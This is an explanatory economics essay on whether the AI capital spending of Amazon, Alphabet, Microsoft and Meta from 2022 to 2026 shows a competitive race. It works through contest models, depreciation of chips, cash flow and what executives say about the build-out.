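# Capital spending and computing build-out as evidence of an AI race

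## What racing means and how spending could reveal it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a firm spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. The firm pays at once but charges the cost against its profits over the years it expects to use the assets. In artificial intelligence, most of this money goes into data centers and the specialized chips inside them. It buys compute, the capacity to train AI models and run them for users, which the industry measures in chips, arithmetic operations or gigawatts of electric power. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers on the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a June 2026 working paper by Wachter and Wachter, puts the capex of the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025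 and cites forecasts of roughly double that for 2026.

Many observers describe this spending as a race. Chia Der Jiun, who heads the Monetary Authority of Singapore, told an investment conference that "a race to scale" and a race to self-improving models sustain the boom, TechNode Global reported. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, titled a 2026 working paper *The AI investment race*. In everyday use, "race" can mean little more than fast growth in a crowded field, so the word needs a narrower definition if spending is to count as evidence of one.

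An actor races when it spends more, or sooner, than it would if its rivals' spending could not affect its own position. For a company, position means its share of the market or its chance of becoming one of the few firms that dominate it. For a government, it may mean standing relative to other states. Racing is hard to identify mainly because nobody can observe what the actor would have spent if its rivals' spending could not affect its position. Racing is also a matter of degree, since a firm might have spent three-quarters of its budget anyway and added the last quarter because of its rivals.

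Firms can compete without racing. In the model of ordinary industries in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (Bustamante and Frésard, 2017), each unit of capacity one firm adds lowers the price the other can charge. A firm that considered only this effect would respond to a rival's expansion by building less.

### The common argument

The inference from spending to a race usually runs like this:

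1. Firms are spending more on AI than the expected returns justify.
2. Only rivalry can explain the excess.
3. Therefore the firms are racing.

In *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), Goswami, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, estimates that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta put about $560 billion into AI infrastructure over 2024 and 2025 and took in roughly $35 billion of AI-specific revenue. He explains the gap with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both players worse off. Two firms can each invest heavily or hold back. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both invest. If only one invests, it scores 4 and its rival scores 1. Investing scores higher whatever the other firm does (2 against 1, or 4 against 3), so both invest and score 2 instead of the 3 they would have scored by holding back.

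Goswami calls the game an approximation. The table leaves out how one firm's lead narrows the other's options, and the logic partly fails if further investment yields less and less capability. A more basic problem is that he assigns the scores by judgment, and in doing so assumes the rivalry. If the firm that holds back alone scored 3 instead of 1, it would no longer do better by matching a rival that invests. We were supposed to learn from the spending whether the true score is nearer 1 or 3.

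The game is also hard to reconcile with the first premise. Each firm invests because that is the better choice for it, and the investment is excessive only for the two firms together.

### Private, joint and social returns

"Expected returns" can refer to three quantities. The private return is what a firm can expect to earn from an investment, given what its rivals do. The joint return is what the investment earns for all the competing firms together, excluding revenue they take from one another. The social return adds the gains and losses of everyone else, especially customers.

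Suppose two firms divide a market in proportion to their spending, and the market is worth $100 billion however much they spend. If each spends $10 billion, each takes $50 billion in revenue and makes a profit of $40 billion. If one firm then doubles its spending to $20 billion, it takes two-thirds of the market and its profit rises to about $47 billion, while the other's falls to about $23 billion. The other firm can raise its profit by doubling its spending too, which leaves each with $30 billion. The second firm's extra $10 billion raised its revenue by about $17 billion, but together the two firms spent an extra $20 billion and their combined revenue stayed the same, because the market did not grow. An auditor of either firm would still find a healthy profit and no sign of excess.

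A rational firm in a race still expects to make money, but it spends more than the joint optimum, the amount that would maximize all the firms' combined profits. Spending more than the firm itself expects to earn back suggests a mistake, managers who want a bigger company, or a noncommercial aim. The first premise of the common argument therefore identifies racing by the wrong kind of overspending.

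The figures people usually cite make it hard to tell whether spending exceeds its private return. Comparing two years of investment with two years of revenue leaves out what the assets earn later. The private return also includes avoided losses. A search company that builds data centers to keep its users from leaving for a rival's chatbot may gain no new revenue and still be right to build.

Firms that are not racing can still spend more than the amount that would maximize their combined profits. Ordinary competitors routinely do, because a firm deciding whether to add capacity ignores how much it will lower its rivals' prices. A cartel would build less, which is one reason governments ban cartels.

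Because customers gain from the extra capacity, an amount that is too much for the firms may be too little for society. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that users would want $124.50 on average, though the median user would want only about $11. Across 115 million users, that average comes to $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update, *What is generative AI worth?*, raises the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. By comparison, the original paper puts the main vendors' worldwide consumer revenue at $14.2 billion in 2025, excluding what businesses pay. The survey question was hypothetical, and a minority of heavy users pulls the average far above the median.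 More importantly, the survey measured the value of having the tools at all, while the case for another data center depends on how much value it would add, which may be much less.

Research and development offers a better-measured parallel. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, studied how listed US firms' research affected other firms from the 1980s to 2015. They used patents to identify firms with similar technology and sales to identify firms in the same markets. Research by firms with similar technology helped a firm because knowledge spreads, while research by market rivals hurt it by taking its customers. The benefit was larger, with a social return of about 58% on the marginal dollar and a private return of 14%. Had the harm been larger, the firms would have been in an "arms race" with too much research overall. These numbers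 shouldn't be applied to data centers, because a research result can spread to other firms at little cost, but a chip that one firm is using is not available to another. *The AI investment race* reaches the opposite conclusion for AI, that contest effects lead firms to over-commit relative to the social return. Whether firms are racing to spend is a separate question from whether the money is wasted.

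### Other reasons to spend

The second premise, that only rivalry could explain very high spending, fails because at least five other explanations are available.

The simplest explanation for the spending is common opportunity, meaning that each firm sees the same profitable technology and would build for it whether or not the others did. Wachter and Wachter favor this explanation and read the spending as evidence of the returns that firms expect. A second explanation is that firms want to keep their options open. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, point out that AI-related assets can look overpriced when investors are paying for legitimate chances of later growth. The same reasoning applies to a firm that buys land and grid connections so that it can build if demand turns out to be strong.

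Competition neglect is the error of building for high demand while overlooking that rivals are building for it too. From outside, it looks the same as racing, but its cause is nearly the opposite, since a racing firm spends because of its rivals.

Some managers may also spend because they like to run larger companies, or because they find it safer to do what other companies do. Bustamante and Frésard discuss an older theory that managers get better evaluations when they copy their peers than when they act alone. National policy can also drive spending. Goswami worries that India could become permanently dependent on imported AI infrastructure, and wants its public compute program to concentrate on running models, where it need not compete with the hyperscalers. A government that follows this advice is spending to avoid dependence, which has little to do with getting ahead of anyone.

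These explanations can all be partly true of a single firm. It might see a real opportunity, overestimate it, and bring its spending forward by a year because of a rival.

### Why moving together proves little

The spending of the largest firms has risen together. They may be reacting to one another, or they may be similar firms facing the same circumstances. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), the econometrician Charles Manski named the difficulty of telling these explanations apart, when members of any group behave alike, the reflection problem. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the observer to someone who watches a person and a mirror image move at almost the same moment. Without some knowledge of optics, the observer cannot tell, even after many more observations, which one moves the other or whether something else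 moves both.

The algebra is short. Manski (1991), in the working-paper version of *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, starts from a linear model that, simplified and applied to capex, reads

$$y = \beta \bar{y} + v$$

where $y$ is a firm's spending, $\bar{y}$ is average spending in its group, $v$ is what the firm would spend on the strength of its own circumstances, and $\beta$ is the pull of the group. If all the firms face the same opportunity, then $v$ is the same for each and everyone spends

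$$y = \frac{v}{1-\beta}.$$

If each firm spends $100 billion, the data fit $\beta = 0$ and $v = 100$, where all the spending is a response to a common opportunity. They fit equally well with $\beta = 0.5$ and $v = 50$, where half the spending is a response to the group, and with $\beta = 0.8$ and $v = 20$, where the opportunity alone would have justified only $20 billion. Spending data alone therefore cannot distinguish these cases. Even a positive $\beta$ would not show that firms are racing, because they can follow one another for reasons other than position.

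Competitors' investment also often moves together. Bustamante and Frésard report a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 between the investment of listed US firms and that of their product-market peers between 1996 and 2011, and few people would say that all of those industries were racing. Besides patterns of behavior, Manski lists controlled experiments and what people say about their own reasons as sources of evidence. Nobody can randomly assign hyperscalers to groups, but outsiders can look for events that come close to an experiment, for firms whose circumstances differ, and for the forecasts on which the spenders acted.

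### Four tests

Four questions put this into practice.

- **RETURNS:** does the spending pay on the spender's own forecasts?
- **RESPONSE:** does it change when a rival's spending changes and news about demand and technology does not?
- **TIMING:** does the actor commit early, or pay extra for speed, when waiting would be informative?
- **COMPARISON:** do actors with the same opportunity but less to lose from coming second spend less?

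The RETURNS test is mostly useful for ruling out racing for profit. If a firm's own forecasts show a loss, even after counting the business it would lose to rivals without the spending, the likelier causes are managers' ambitions, national policy or a mistake. A forecast of profit is consistent with racing, common opportunity and competition neglect, since a firm that neglects competition also expects a profit, but mistakenly. The forecast has to cover the whole range of outcomes. A firm that pays $60 billion for a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 billion will probably lose its money, but the average payoff is $100 billion.

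Outsiders rarely see forecasts of this kind. They can't easily reconstruct them from the accounts either, because the big cloud providers don't report AI separately from older services, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes. Wang and Chen add that any payback calculation depends on how long the equipment lasts, how fully the owner uses it and what customers will pay.

A firm's response to a rival's spending is the evidence closest to the definition of racing. The ideal test would be a rival cutting its budget for a reason specific to that rival, such as a refused building permit, while the outlook for AI stays the same. A firm that is racing should then slow down. A firm that is only pursuing the same opportunity as its rival has no strategic reason to slow down, and might even build more to serve the customers its rival cannot.

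Bustamante and Frésard found a statistical stand-in for such events. For a furniture maker in Austin with a competitor in Boston, for example, they would use the investment of Boston firms in unrelated trades, such as footwear, to isolate the part of the competitor's investment that reflects local knowledge the Austin firm lacks. Across more than 6,000 listed firms, a rise of one standard deviation in peers' investment led the average firm to invest about 10% more than usual. The published version, *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (2021), reports the pattern in a large majority of sectors.

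That looks like racing, but they attribute it to learning. A firm that sees a competitor build infers that the competitor knows something about demand. This complicates the RESPONSE test, because a rival's spending also conveys information. The learning effect was stronger among smaller firms with less precise information, so a sharp reaction by one hyperscaler to another would be somewhat harder to attribute to learning. Still, nobody has precise information about demand for AI five years out. Firms also react to false signals. In *Ripple Effects of Noise on Corporate Investment*, Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues (2016) found that companies cut investment after their peers' share prices fell for reasons unrelated to the business, apparently because managers could not tell noise from information.

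The lack of a reaction to a rival's budget announcement also proves little. A racer that already buys every chip it can get cannot buy more in response, and one that foresaw the rival's budget will have responded before the announcement.

The logic of TIMING depends on a firm being unable to undo its investment. Suppose a data center costs $100 million and has even odds of being worth $180 million or $60 million, and a year's delay would reveal which. Building now earns $20 million on average. Waiting, and building only if the data center is worth $180 million, earns $40 million on average, minus whatever the firm forgoes during the year. A firm with no rivals waits if it would forgo less than $20 million. A firm that expects a rival to take the customers during that year may build at once, and *The AI investment race* gives this kind of rush a central role in its account of the boom.

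A firm may also commit early for reasons other than racing, for example because customers are already waiting. Goswami reports that under 1% of rentable data-center space in Northern Virginia, the largest US market, stood empty in 2024, and that new gas plants take three to five years from financing to operation. Anyone who wants power in 2030 therefore has to order it well ahead, even without rivals. An early payment for land or a grid connection can leave the firm free to decide later whether to build. An early order for chips is better evidence of haste, because chips age fast and ordering them gives up that freedom.

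One way to try to get around the reflection problem is to compare firms whose circumstances differ. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) describes Apple as a notable exception among the seven largest US technology companies, with a cautious strategy and no comparable jump in AI spending. If Apple sees the same opportunity as the others and has less to lose by coming second, its restraint suggests that part of their spending is racing. But firms with less to lose by coming second often also gain less from building. Apple does not rent out computing capacity on the scale of Amazon or Microsoft, so a new data center is worth less to it even if no one is racing. It can also use AI without building its own computing capacity. The same study suggests that most large companies do this by renting AI services from cloud providers, and that their use of AI therefore has little connection to their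 own capital spending.

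## The four largest spenders, 2022 to 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $150 billion on capital assets in 2022 and about the same in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their spending then rose by roughly two-thirds a year, to $245 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026.

| Billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
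|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 58 | 31 | 28 | 32 | 150 |
| 2023 | 48 | 32 | 41 | 28 | 150 |
| 2024 | 78 | 53 | 76 | 39 | 245 |
| 2025 | 128 | 91 | 118 | 72 | 410 |
| 2026 (plans) | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 |

The figures up to 2025 follow the companies' own accounts, with small differences from rounding. For example, Amazon reported operating cash flow of $139.5 billion for 2025 and free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, of $11.2 billion. The difference is about $128 billion, which matches the table. The 2026 plans come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four companies' spending.

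Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital spending at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, up 84% from a year earlier. That total combines $78.7 billion at Amazon, $51.4 billion at Alphabet, $45.2 billion at Microsoft and $34.9 billion at Meta. Amazon's own figure is $75.9 billion, according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on the company's call with investors. Fitzgerald's Amazon figure is higher because it includes leases, which Amazon's headline figure excludes. Using Amazon's figure, the four spent about $207 billion.

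The plans leave $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, so the total would stay near its third-quarter level. Amazon's cash-flow statements imply that it had spent about $172 billion of its planned $220 billion by the end of September. That leaves $48 billion for the fourth quarter, after $76 billion in the third, so Amazon will have to slow its spending sharply or exceed its plan. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks, by his own extrapolation, that a combined trillion dollars is likely.

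### What the totals count

A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat as a purchase. Microsoft includes these leases in its capital spending when they begin, so its total depends partly on when other companies finish their buildings. In October, Microsoft cut its plan for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. An observer applying the RESPONSE test could easily have mistaken the cut for restraint.

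Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June. It spent about $88 billion in fiscal 2025 and about $118 billion in calendar 2025, so comparing its fiscal 2025 with the other companies' calendar 2025 understates its spending by about $30 billion.

Some of this spending has little to do with AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites. By Fitzgerald's figures, its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the third quarter's $78.7 billion, or about 65%. AWS also sells ordinary storage and computing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that customers who buy AI services then use more of these too, so even Amazon could not cleanly separate its AI spending from the rest.

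The totals also miss some AI investment. Alphabet now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, and books unsold systems as inventory. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

Purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy later, are much larger. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of them at the end of September, according to its quarterly filing. That is more than four years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. But the contracts cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, and electricity is a running cost, not capital spending. Servers are counted as capital spending on delivery, so adding the commitments to future spending plans would count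 the same servers twice. The commitments may be more useful than capex for the TIMING test because they show how far ahead Alphabet has bound itself, though how tightly depends on the cancellation terms.

Companies can also keep a project off their balance sheets. Meta owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Other investors put up the remaining $33 billion or so, which Meta's capital spending does not include. Alphabet has promised $98.5 billion in guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, and must pay if the data centers' tenants stop paying. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) warn in *Financing the AI boom* that some of the industry's financing structures may hide debt in this way.

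### What $730 billion has to earn

The four companies don't publish the forecasts that the RETURNS test calls for, but it is possible to work out what those forecasts would have to contain. Take $730 billion, the middle of the 2026 plans. Alphabet says that about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% on data centers, which last between seven and 40. Suppose that all four companies divide their money this way, that the buildings last 20 years, and that investors want 10% a year on the initial outlay. The required income per year, in billions of dollars, is then

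$$\frac{0.65 \times 730}{6} + \frac{0.35 \times 730}{20} + 0.10 \times 730 \approx 79 + 13 + 73 = 165.$$

The first two terms cover the cost of replacing the assets as they wear out, and the third is the return. Customers would have to pay for power and staff on top of the $165 billion. If servers last only four years, the first term rises to $119 billion and the total to about $204 billion.

Charging 10% on the full outlay every year is a strict standard, because the firm recovers part of its money over time. Treating the outlay like a mortgage at 10%, with equal yearly payments, lowers the requirement to about $139 billion, or $180 billion if the servers last four years. Under either method, the requirement covers only one year's purchases, and the firm also has to recover the cost of its 2025 and 2027 purchases.

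Cloud sales are growing fast enough to make such sums conceivable. Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion for the third quarter, up 39%. Google Cloud's sales rose 103% to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Together, their annualized sales were about $114 billion higher than a year earlier. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew 48%. Azure brought in about $75 billion in the year to June 2025, so that growth would add at least another $36 billion. The companies still have to pay for power and staff out of the combined $150 billion increase, but they bought the machines that generate it largely with the smaller budgets of 2025 and early 2026.

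Operating income allows a closer comparison because it is what remains after power, staff and depreciation, the yearly charge for wear. AWS and Google Cloud together earned $13.9 billion more operating income in the third quarter than a year earlier, or about $56 billion at an annual rate. Over those twelve months, Amazon and Alphabet spent about $371 billion on capital assets, including warehouses. The extra profit is 15% of that spending, compared with 10% in the example. This rough estimate probably overstates the return, because the cloud businesses would have grown somewhat without the new machines and much of the machines' cost has not yet been deducted from profit. Alphabet's depreciation rose 49% over the year, while its capital spending rose 114%.

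Orders point the same way. Customers have signed contracts for $578 billion of services that AWS has yet to deliver, and Alphabet's equivalent backlog is $567.7 billion. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*, from the start of the year, put the backlog of its cloud business at $240 billion. But a backlog is worth its stated value only if the customers can pay. Some of the largest are AI developers that depend on investors' money, some of which comes from the cloud companies themselves, and $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a stake. Amazon also lists Meta among its new AWS agreements. Meta's payments to Amazon raise Amazon's private return but not the joint return of the four companies.

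All three cloud companies describe a shortage. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and Jassy said that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and customers take the capacity almost as fast. Profit margins make it unlikely that the clouds as a whole are running short because they sell below cost to win customers. Operating income rose over the year from about 35% to 39% of sales at AWS, and from 24% to 36% at Google Cloud.

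Alphabet and Meta also use much of their computing capacity themselves, and the return on that use is harder to see. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and some investors fear that AI is hurting the business. Search brings in $63 billion a quarter, so if spending on AI prevents the loss of a tenth of that, Alphabet keeps about $25 billion a year in revenue that won't show up as growth.

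The spending seems to be profitable, or nearly so, as long as demand holds up and the servers last as long as the companies assume in their accounts, so there is less need to explain it by managers' vanity or error. Profitability does not help determine whether the companies are racing each other or responding to the same opportunity.

### The revenue-gap forecasts

Several well-known estimates are gloomier. In *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024), David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia doubled the chipmaker Nvidia's expected yearly sales, because chips are about half the cost of a data center. He then doubled the result so that the businesses renting the capacity could earn a 50% margin. This gave $600 billion in required yearly revenue. He generously assumed that the industry would earn $100 billion a year from AI, which left a shortfall of $500 billion.

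Cahn's method charges the full cost of one year's equipment against one year's revenue. For 2026, it would double the $730 billion of spending and require nearly $1.5 trillion in revenue. The calculation above gives $165 billion plus running costs, mainly because it spreads the cost over the years in which the equipment earns money.

In September 2025 the consultancy Bain forecast that AI firms would fall about $800 billion short of the revenue they need to pay for their capital spending in 2030. Two months later the bank JPMorgan estimated that the industry would need about $650 billion of revenue a year to earn 10% on its investments through 2030. Both forecasts assume that the building goes ahead. If revenue disappoints, the companies can build less in 2028 and 2029 and would then need less revenue.

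Revenue has since grown faster than one might have expected from Cahn's figures. From autumn 2025 to autumn 2026, AWS and Google Cloud added more to their yearly sales than the $100 billion he allowed for the whole industry's AI revenue, though not all of the increase came from AI. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would roughly double its sales from the current rate of $184 billion a year. But the four companies' spending has tripled since 2024, so they also need more revenue. The 2024 warning has not been refuted, but the 2030 gap is still only a forecast.

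Cloud sales are not comparable to the revenue in these estimates. Cahn's $600 billion is what the final users of AI pay, while much of the cloud providers' sales are to AI developers, who must eventually recover that cost from their own customers.

### How long the chips last

After demand, the largest uncertainty in calculating returns is how long the servers last. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition in AI, argues that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, while their owners spread the cost over five or six. Using the shorter lives, it raises Bain's estimate of the 2030 shortfall from $800 billion to over $1.5 trillion.

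An unnamed Google engineer told the trade press that AI chips running at 60% to 70% of capacity physically last one or two years, three at most. Older chips also become obsolete as newer ones improve. Nvidia's 2024 generation runs AI models four to five times faster than its 2022 generation, and the draft estimates that producing the same output costs about five times as much on a three-year-old chip as on a current one.

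The companies make somewhat different assumptions about how long their servers will last. Alphabet assumes six years. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, giving the pace of AI development as a reason. In the same month as Amazon's change, Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

One anonymous engineer's word is weak evidence for the claim about physical failure. If chips commonly failed within two years, those from 2023 and 2024 should already have forced large write-offs. The growth of Alphabet's equipment could also account for the entire 49% rise in its depreciation. Obsolescence is the better argument, but an owner won't necessarily scrap an old chip because a new one is faster. The owner has already paid for the old chip and will keep running it as long as it brings in more than its power and upkeep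 cost, which can be a long time when customers are waiting for capacity of any kind. A shortage of electricity gives the owner a reason to replace it sooner, because a new chip could do several times as much with the same power.

The current depreciation schedules therefore look defensible while the shortage lasts, but less so once supply catches up. If the servers that Amazon and Alphabet bought over the past year last four years instead of six, the extra depreciation reduces the cloud businesses' $56 billion of additional profit by about $20 billion a year, and the return falls from 15% to about 10%. If they last three years, the return falls to about 4%.

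The draft also theorizes that understated costs let the big companies price low and sign up business customers now, while the market is taking shape, and that those customers will find it too expensive to leave once the true costs emerge. A firm with this plan would be in a race, spending early to win customers before a rival does. The rising cloud margins are some evidence against this theory, though they are calculated using depreciation schedules that the draft disputes.

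### Where the cash comes from

Free cash flow shows whether the companies' operations bring in enough cash to cover their capital spending. Fitzgerald calculates that the four had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion. The whole decline came from higher investment, as its operations brought in 29% more cash than the year before.

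Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter, which left free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion. The shortfall also reflected a 13% fall in operating cash flow, partly because Alphabet was building up its stock of TPU systems and paid a $5.2 billion European fine. The company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter and bought back no shares.

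In January, Aldasoro and colleagues had predicted a move from cash to borrowing, and considered issuing new shares an unattractive way to raise money. They also noticed that private lenders charged AI companies almost exactly what they charged other borrowers, about six percentage points over the benchmark rate, while share prices implied exceptional profits. Either the lenders or the shareholders are probably misjudging the risk.

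Any business that invests faster than it grows will have negative free cash flow for a while, though this is often cited as a sign of recklessness. A company with $578 billion of orders has a good reason to invest. The companies' choice to keep investing at this speed after using up the cheapest money is more interesting. Alphabet also rents capacity from outside suppliers such as SpaceX to serve large customers until its own is ready. Its managers admitted in July that this is expensive in the short term, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript with a summary in Chinese. Under the TIMING test, renting at that expense would point to racing if the customers were not already waiting.

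### What the executives say

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the best-known reason for the build-out on an earnings call in July 2024. He said that for Alphabet, "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He added that the company could put surplus long-lasting infrastructure to other uses, and that not being at the frontier had a much more significant downside.

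The arithmetic behind this is sound. Suppose that building too much would cost a company $20 billion and building too little would cost it $60 billion. It should then build whenever it thinks the chance of strong demand is above one in four, even if spare capacity is the more likely outcome. Whether this describes a race depends on where the $60 billion loss comes from. If it is profit on customers who go unserved for a year or two, Pichai's statement describes an opportunity common to all the companies and the value of keeping options open. If it comes from permanently losing users to a rival that built first, he is describing a race. His remark about the frontier suggests a race, because a company can only be at the frontier relative to others. His remark about other uses suggests a common opportunity, but it is weaker now than in 2024 if the critics are even partly right about chip lifetimes.

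Jassy gave a more cheerful explanation in October 2026. He called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in". Taken alone, this is almost purely an argument from common opportunity, but it does not explain why the opportunity can't wait. 鲍 reports a motive for racing from the same call, that Amazon has to invest to keep its leading position. Jassy also said he expects six to eight comparable leading AI models to exist side by side within two or three years, with most companies using several. Someone who believes this has less reason to fear that one company will take the whole market for models, but may still worry about which cloud those models run on.

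Executives speak to investors to justify their budgets, and citing customer demand is safer than admitting fear of a rival. Their mentions of rivals or competitive position therefore probably deserve more weight than their talk of demand, but such mentions are rare. Fitzgerald counts how often each company brings up superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and found no mentions from Amazon or Alphabet in October. Alphabet's July call is the main exception. Its managers called the competition among leading models fierce. They also said that the company's chips go first to frontier research toward AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and only then to search, YouTube and the cloud, whereas a company that was only filling orders would have put its paying customers first.

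## A central bank study that models the spending as a race

Company accounts and earnings calls don't show how much of the spending is due to rivalry. In *The AI investment race*, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), instead assumes a race and calculates how much the firms in it would spend. In his model, firms compete for a few dominant positions and end up investing about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra sales. The views are his own and not necessarily those of the BIS.

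### The simplest contest

It is easier to judge these estimates after working through a contest with fewer moving parts. Suppose that $n$ equal firms compete for a prize worth $V$, and that each firm's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent. A raffle works like this, since someone who buys a fifth of the tickets has a one-in-five chance. If a firm spends $x$ and its rivals together spend $R$, the firm's expected profit is

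$$\frac{x}{x+R}V - x.$$

Each extra dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by less than the one before. The firm therefore spends until another dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

$$\frac{R}{(x+R)^2}V = 1.$$

Equal firms spend equal amounts, so $R = (n-1)x$ and $x + R = nx$. Substituting these gives

$$x = \frac{n-1}{n^2}V.$$

Each firm has a $1/n$ chance of the prize, so after subtracting what it spends it expects a profit of $V/n^2$.

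With four firms and a prize of $1 trillion, each firm spends $187.5 billion, for a total of $750 billion. A one-in-four chance of the prize is worth $250 billion, so each firm expects a profit of $62.5 billion. No firm can do better by changing only its own budget. A firm's expected profit would fall to about $51 billion if it spent $100 billion, and to about $48 billion if it spent $300 billion. But if all four firms agreed to spend only $10 billion each, they would each expect a profit of $240 billion.

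The total of $750 billion is close to the $720 billion to $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. This similarity is not evidence of a race, because the trillion-dollar prize is an arbitrary choice. With a prize of $100 billion, the total would be $75 billion. The formula also covers everything the firms spend on the contest, which could last many years, while the planned spending is for one year.

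Firms in a contest have little protection if the prize turns out smaller than expected. Suppose the $1 trillion is the average of two equally likely outcomes, $1.5 trillion and $500 billion. In the bad outcome, the four firms have spent $750 billion on a $500 billion prize, so together they lose $250 billion even though none of them made a mistake. If they had agreed to spend $10 billion each, they would still have made $460 billion together.

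The contest also shows a weakness in the RESPONSE test, under which a racing firm should slow down when a rival cuts its budget for its own reasons. Suppose one of the four firms can't get building permits and has to stop at $100 billion. The other three then each raise their spending from $187.5 billion to about $204 billion, because total spending has fallen and an extra dollar buys a larger share of it. They are clearly racing, since a firm with no rivals could win the prize by spending almost nothing. A firm that builds more after a rival's cut may therefore be racing or just serving the customers its rival cannot. The test works better for races in which each firm tries to match the others.

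The same equations also describe a market without a prize. Suppose customers spend a fixed $1 trillion on computing whatever the price, and every firm sells its capacity at the going rate. A firm's revenue is then its share of total capacity times $1 trillion, just as in the raffle. Four firms again spend $750 billion, so an observer who saw only their budgets could not tell the market from the raffle. In the market, customers get computing for their money, though they pay $1.33 for capacity that costs $1 to provide. The socially efficient total there is $1 trillion, so the firms build too little. In the raffle, the efficient total is close to zero because spending only decides who wins.

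### From a contest to a boom and a bust

In Rungcharoenkitkul's contest, firms commit money early to get a head start, before anyone knows how productive the technology will be. They finance part of the spending by borrowing and by taking stakes in one another. If AI turns out to be very productive, the boom can continue, but if revenue disappoints, firms with heavy debts have to sell assets. AI hardware has few uses outside AI, so the natural buyers are other AI firms, which are short of cash for the same reason. The hardware therefore sells for much less than it cost. Shleifer and Vishny made the general version of this argument in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992).

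The losses grow with debt, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. One firm's failure can also spread to others through the stakes and contracts that connect them, especially if a few firms are at the center of the network.

AI companies have borrowed more. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that bond sales by AI firms more than tripled, from $79 billion in 2023 to $243 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have doubled their debts in five years, adding about $350 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. The added debt makes a bust more dangerous whatever its cause, but a firm that isn't racing may also borrow because it expects a good return and has run out of cash.

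Rungcharoenkitkul calls the 1.5 figure a conservative baseline. The benchmark is the socially efficient level of investment, which by the usual definition counts customers' gains as well as the firms' profits. The midpoint of the four companies' plans for 2026 is $730 billion. If they were overinvesting by the baseline ratio, the efficient amount would be about $490 billion and a third of the spending would be excess. At the higher ratio, the efficient amount would be about $240 billion and two-thirds would be excess. Demand probably matters this much because, when it is inelastic, extra capacity adds little value once the keenest customers have enough, but a firm can still gain from building it by taking revenue from rivals.

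Nobody knows how elastic demand for AI will be in 2030, so an estimate that can double depending on that assumption is a rough guide at best.

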